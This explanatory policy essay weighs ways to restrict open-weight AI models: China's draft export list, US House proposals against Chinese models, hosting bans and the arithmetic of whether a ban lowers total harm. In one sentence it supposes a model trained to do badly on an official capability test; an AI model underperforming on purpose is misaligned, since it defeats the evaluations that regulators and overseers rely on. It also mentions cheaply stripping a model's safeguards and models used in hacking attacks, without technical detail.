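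China's draft export controls of 16 October define some classes by capability. According to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026), the draft would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding vulnerabilities. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports 14 new prohibitions and 26 new restrictions, 23 of them on AI. The draft would also prohibit exporting the core technology of large models trained on China's most sensitive data.

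A rule of this kind applies without a new order to later models that have the capability, including close relatives of a restricted model. But enforcing it requires measuring the capability, and a developer could train a model to do badly on the official test, much as Nvidia designed chips to fall just under each export limit. The draft would also restrict tools for repairing software as well as tools for attacking it, because both start by finding the flaw.

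AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports. This rewards developers who publish early. When EconoTimes described the draft on 22 October, people could already download GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai had withheld in August because of its hacking ability. The draft's limits on vulnerability discovery may therefore never apply to it. (Nothing shows that Z.ai published the weights for that reason.)

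Two Republican committee chairs in the US House of Representatives, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, want to restrict AI models by country of origin. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) was published on 20 November. It followed a seven-month investigation that included document requests to Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which develops the coding tool Cursor. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, counts 12 recommendations, including bans on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

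The chairs compare the models to equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which Congress later paid $5 billion to remove from American networks along with equipment from ZTE, but they admit that a model is harder to trace. In the report's foreword, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns that a company can download a model once, alter it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. A ban based on origin gives suppliers a reason to disguise models in this way. The chairs propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, but it works only if suppliers fill it in honestly.

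A model's country of origin is also a poor guide to how dangerous it is. The federal contract ban would cover a small Chinese model that sorts customer complaints, but not an equally open French model that was good at hacking. The ban does little to prevent misuse, though it makes more sense if the aim is to avoid depending on China. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, shares that concern and describes China's strategy as giving the weights away and selling the products around them.

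### Private copies or commercial hosts

MacCarthy wants to ban open-weight models that fail safety tests, and would enforce the ban against websites such as Hugging Face and cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. These hosts are few and easy to find, like the internet providers that Britain ordered to block pirate sites. MacCarthy accepts that the models would survive underground, but expects ordinary companies to avoid them, as they avoid other illegal goods.

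MacCarthy answers the slogan about outlaws by noting that many countries have banned guns and made the public safer. The comparison is imperfect because every gun has to be manufactured and carried, while one surviving copy of a model can supply everyone. It works better for large models, because someone with a private copy still needs expensive hardware or a cloud company willing to run it.

Banning possession as well would add little, since the police have no practical way to check what people run at home. It would also turn every existing user into an offender with a reason to hide. A researcher who found a flaw in a banned model, for example, could not report it without admitting to a crime.

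American law also makes hosting and services easier to restrict than downloads. According to Stout, the Entity List, a US trade blacklist, restricts exports to a company but not downloads from it. SiliconANGLE disagrees, writing that listing Chinese developers would have effectively stopped American companies from using their models without a licence. But American developers were using models from Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, when it was already on the list, which supports Stout's view.

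A ban under emergency powers on a free file of model weights would face a legal exemption for informational materials, which courts used in 2020 to block parts of the restrictions on TikTok. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether weights count as speech.

China's draft does the reverse, restricting copies of models but not services. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that foreigners could keep using Chinese models through apps, websites and programming interfaces, but that transferring a model abroad or running it on foreign servers would require more oversight. The podcast Trivium China describes Beijing and Washington as restricting the same models from opposite directions.

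If the Chinese rules reduced the supply of new open weights, some foreign users would move from private machines to servers in China. Their requests would become easier for Chinese companies to see, but no easier for the users' own governments. Whether AI use has become harder to detect can therefore depend on who is trying to detect it.

### What people may use instead

An article in Tech Policy Press warns that broad export restrictions may move activity to other countries and make it harder to track where models go. Both effects are most likely when people have no acceptable legal alternative. Fable 5's users had one, because they could still use Anthropic's other models.

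The House chairs want an American open-weight programme, and The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes legislation with a similar aim. The chairs found that companies choose Chinese models for their price, flexibility and performance, and that no American open-weight model competes on those terms. A good American alternative would remove most companies' reason to hide a Chinese model inside a renamed product. But it would be legal to use without supervision, and as easy as the Chinese models to download and strip of its safeguards.

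In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose that developers release a model more openly the safer it has proved in tests. Weaker models could be released freely, while access to the riskiest would stay restricted. They also explain why a licence is a poor substitute for such limits. Meta's licence prohibited military use, yet its open-weight models were allegedly used in Chinese military work. Just Security also recommends judging each model separately, because export controls on all open models would require developers to identify every user, which would end open access.

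A legal route also has to be quick. China already requires companies to register certain exports, although its list is still a draft, and DeepSeek and MiniMax completed registration within six days of the draft's publication. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, quotes an account linked to state television as saying that AI companies can carry on "as usual". With approval that fast, few companies would bother to evade the rules. The rules may also not be restricting much yet.

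Most of these measures are too new or too weakly enforced to provide evidence of their side effects.

| Measure | What it restricts | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| US rule of January 2025 | Closed weights above a compute limit | Not enforced |
| US order of June 2026 | Two named models | Lifted after 18 days |
| US safety review | Advanced models, apparently only closed ones | Operating; framework unpublished in October |
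| US bill on open models | Nothing; promotes American models and publicises Chinese risks | Advanced in Congress in September |
| House chairs' proposals | Chinese models in federal work and sensitive infrastructure | Recommendations published in November |
| China's draft list | Exports of 23 AI technologies | Final list pending in late October; registration required |

### When a stronger product defeats a ban

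Even a badly designed restriction can do more good than harm. Total harm is the number of users multiplied by the average harm per user. If 30 percent of users remain after a ban, the average harm per user must rise to more than 3.3 times its previous level (1 / 0.3) before total harm rises. If half remain, it must more than double.

Prohibition can be checked in this way, with gallons of alcohol in place of harm. On Levine and Reinarman's figures, the volume of drink per person in 1930 was about a third of its 1915 level, and the average drink was about 1.9 times as strong. Multiplying the two leaves 63 percent of the alcohol. Drink would have had to become three times as strong to cancel the fall in volume. (This leaves out poisoned liquor and crime.)

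The average harm per user is misleading when the people who stop are not typical. Suppose 900 casual users do 1 unit of harm each, 100 determined users do 91 each, and a ban stops 700 of the casual users and none of the determined ones.

| | Casual users | Determined users | Total harm | Average per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the ban | 900 | 100 | 10,000 | 10 |
| After the ban | 200 | 100 | 9,300 | 31 |

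The number of users has fallen by 70 percent, but harm has fallen by only 7 percent. The average user is now 3.1 times as harmful, although the remaining users have not changed their behaviour. The ban would increase total harm if the determined users became just 8 percent more harmful, for example by moving to a model that refuses less. The police action against attack-for-hire services may have followed this pattern, since visits to the returning sites fell much more than attacks did.

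Rare disasters are harder still to account for. Suppose a ban cuts the number of $1,000 frauds from 1,000 a year to 300, saving $700,000. Suppose it also pushes a few people towards unmonitored models, which raises the yearly chance of a $10 billion attack from 1 in 100,000 to 10 in 100,000. The expected yearly loss from such an attack rises by $900,000, so the ban does more harm than good. But in almost every year no attack happens, and the statistics show only the 70 percent fall in fraud.

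The same arithmetic can favour a ban. A ban that prevented no frauds would still be worth $900,000 a year if it reduced the chance of the attack from 10 in 100,000 to 1 in 100,000. Nobody can measure chances this small from past events, so people who disagree about them will also disagree about the ban, whatever happens to the number of users.

### Copies that nobody can recall

Anthropic took Fable 5 offline in an evening, but Z.ai cannot do the same with the published weights of GLM-5.3. The House chairs report that removing the safeguards from Z.ai's latest model costs a few thousand dollars in computing. They also report that an American developer found the model about as good at building complete exploits as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

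The best argument for acting before release is that a developer can still publish a harmless model later if a government holds it back by mistake, but the government cannot take back a dangerous model once it has allowed its release. This argument holds only if nobody else publishes an equally capable model in the meantime. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that one company can freely release what another considers too dangerous, and MacCarthy's plan depends on cooperation with China for the same reason.

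Critics reply that a ban first affects the people who obey it. MacCarthy quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who expects an American ban to stop only legitimate companies and researchers while "bad actors abroad would simply download" the weights. The chairs' own example supports Peng's point, because a rule for American federal contractors would not have stopped the break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October. The attackers reportedly used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

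Stout adds that a $200-a-month subscription cannot protect billions of devices. Open models that run locally may be the only affordable way to detect phishing or review security logs on that scale. DARPA, the US military's research agency, released the systems from its AI security contest as open source partly for this reason.

The objection is strongest against a ban on all open-weight models. A ban on only the most capable ones would leave defenders with older models, which may be good enough to spot a phishing email. Defenders need the best models mainly to find new flaws before attackers do, and a government can license those models to defenders, as the Commerce Department did with Mythos 5. The International Center for Law & Economics would put more effort into cloud services, programming interfaces and identity checks, where companies can see how people use a model. These measures help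 with hosted models but do nothing about a copy on a private computer.

Astral Codex Ten would rather wait, because it expects governments to react strongly after the first serious attack and doubts that the first one would be catastrophic. The median death toll in the bioterrorism incidents by non-state groups that Wikipedia lists is zero, and AI would make such attacks twice as deadly before it made them a thousand times as deadly. It also acknowledges the best objection, which is that these attacks are so rare, and AI improves so fast, that nobody may attempt one before AI makes them far deadlier.

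The harm from waiting to pass a ban also depends on the type of attack. A ban passed after the first attack would limit new releases, but the attacker's model would still be in circulation. If the attack was a hack, people could repair the flaws the model had found, and it would gradually become less useful. If the model had helped someone make a pathogen, it could help the next person just as well.
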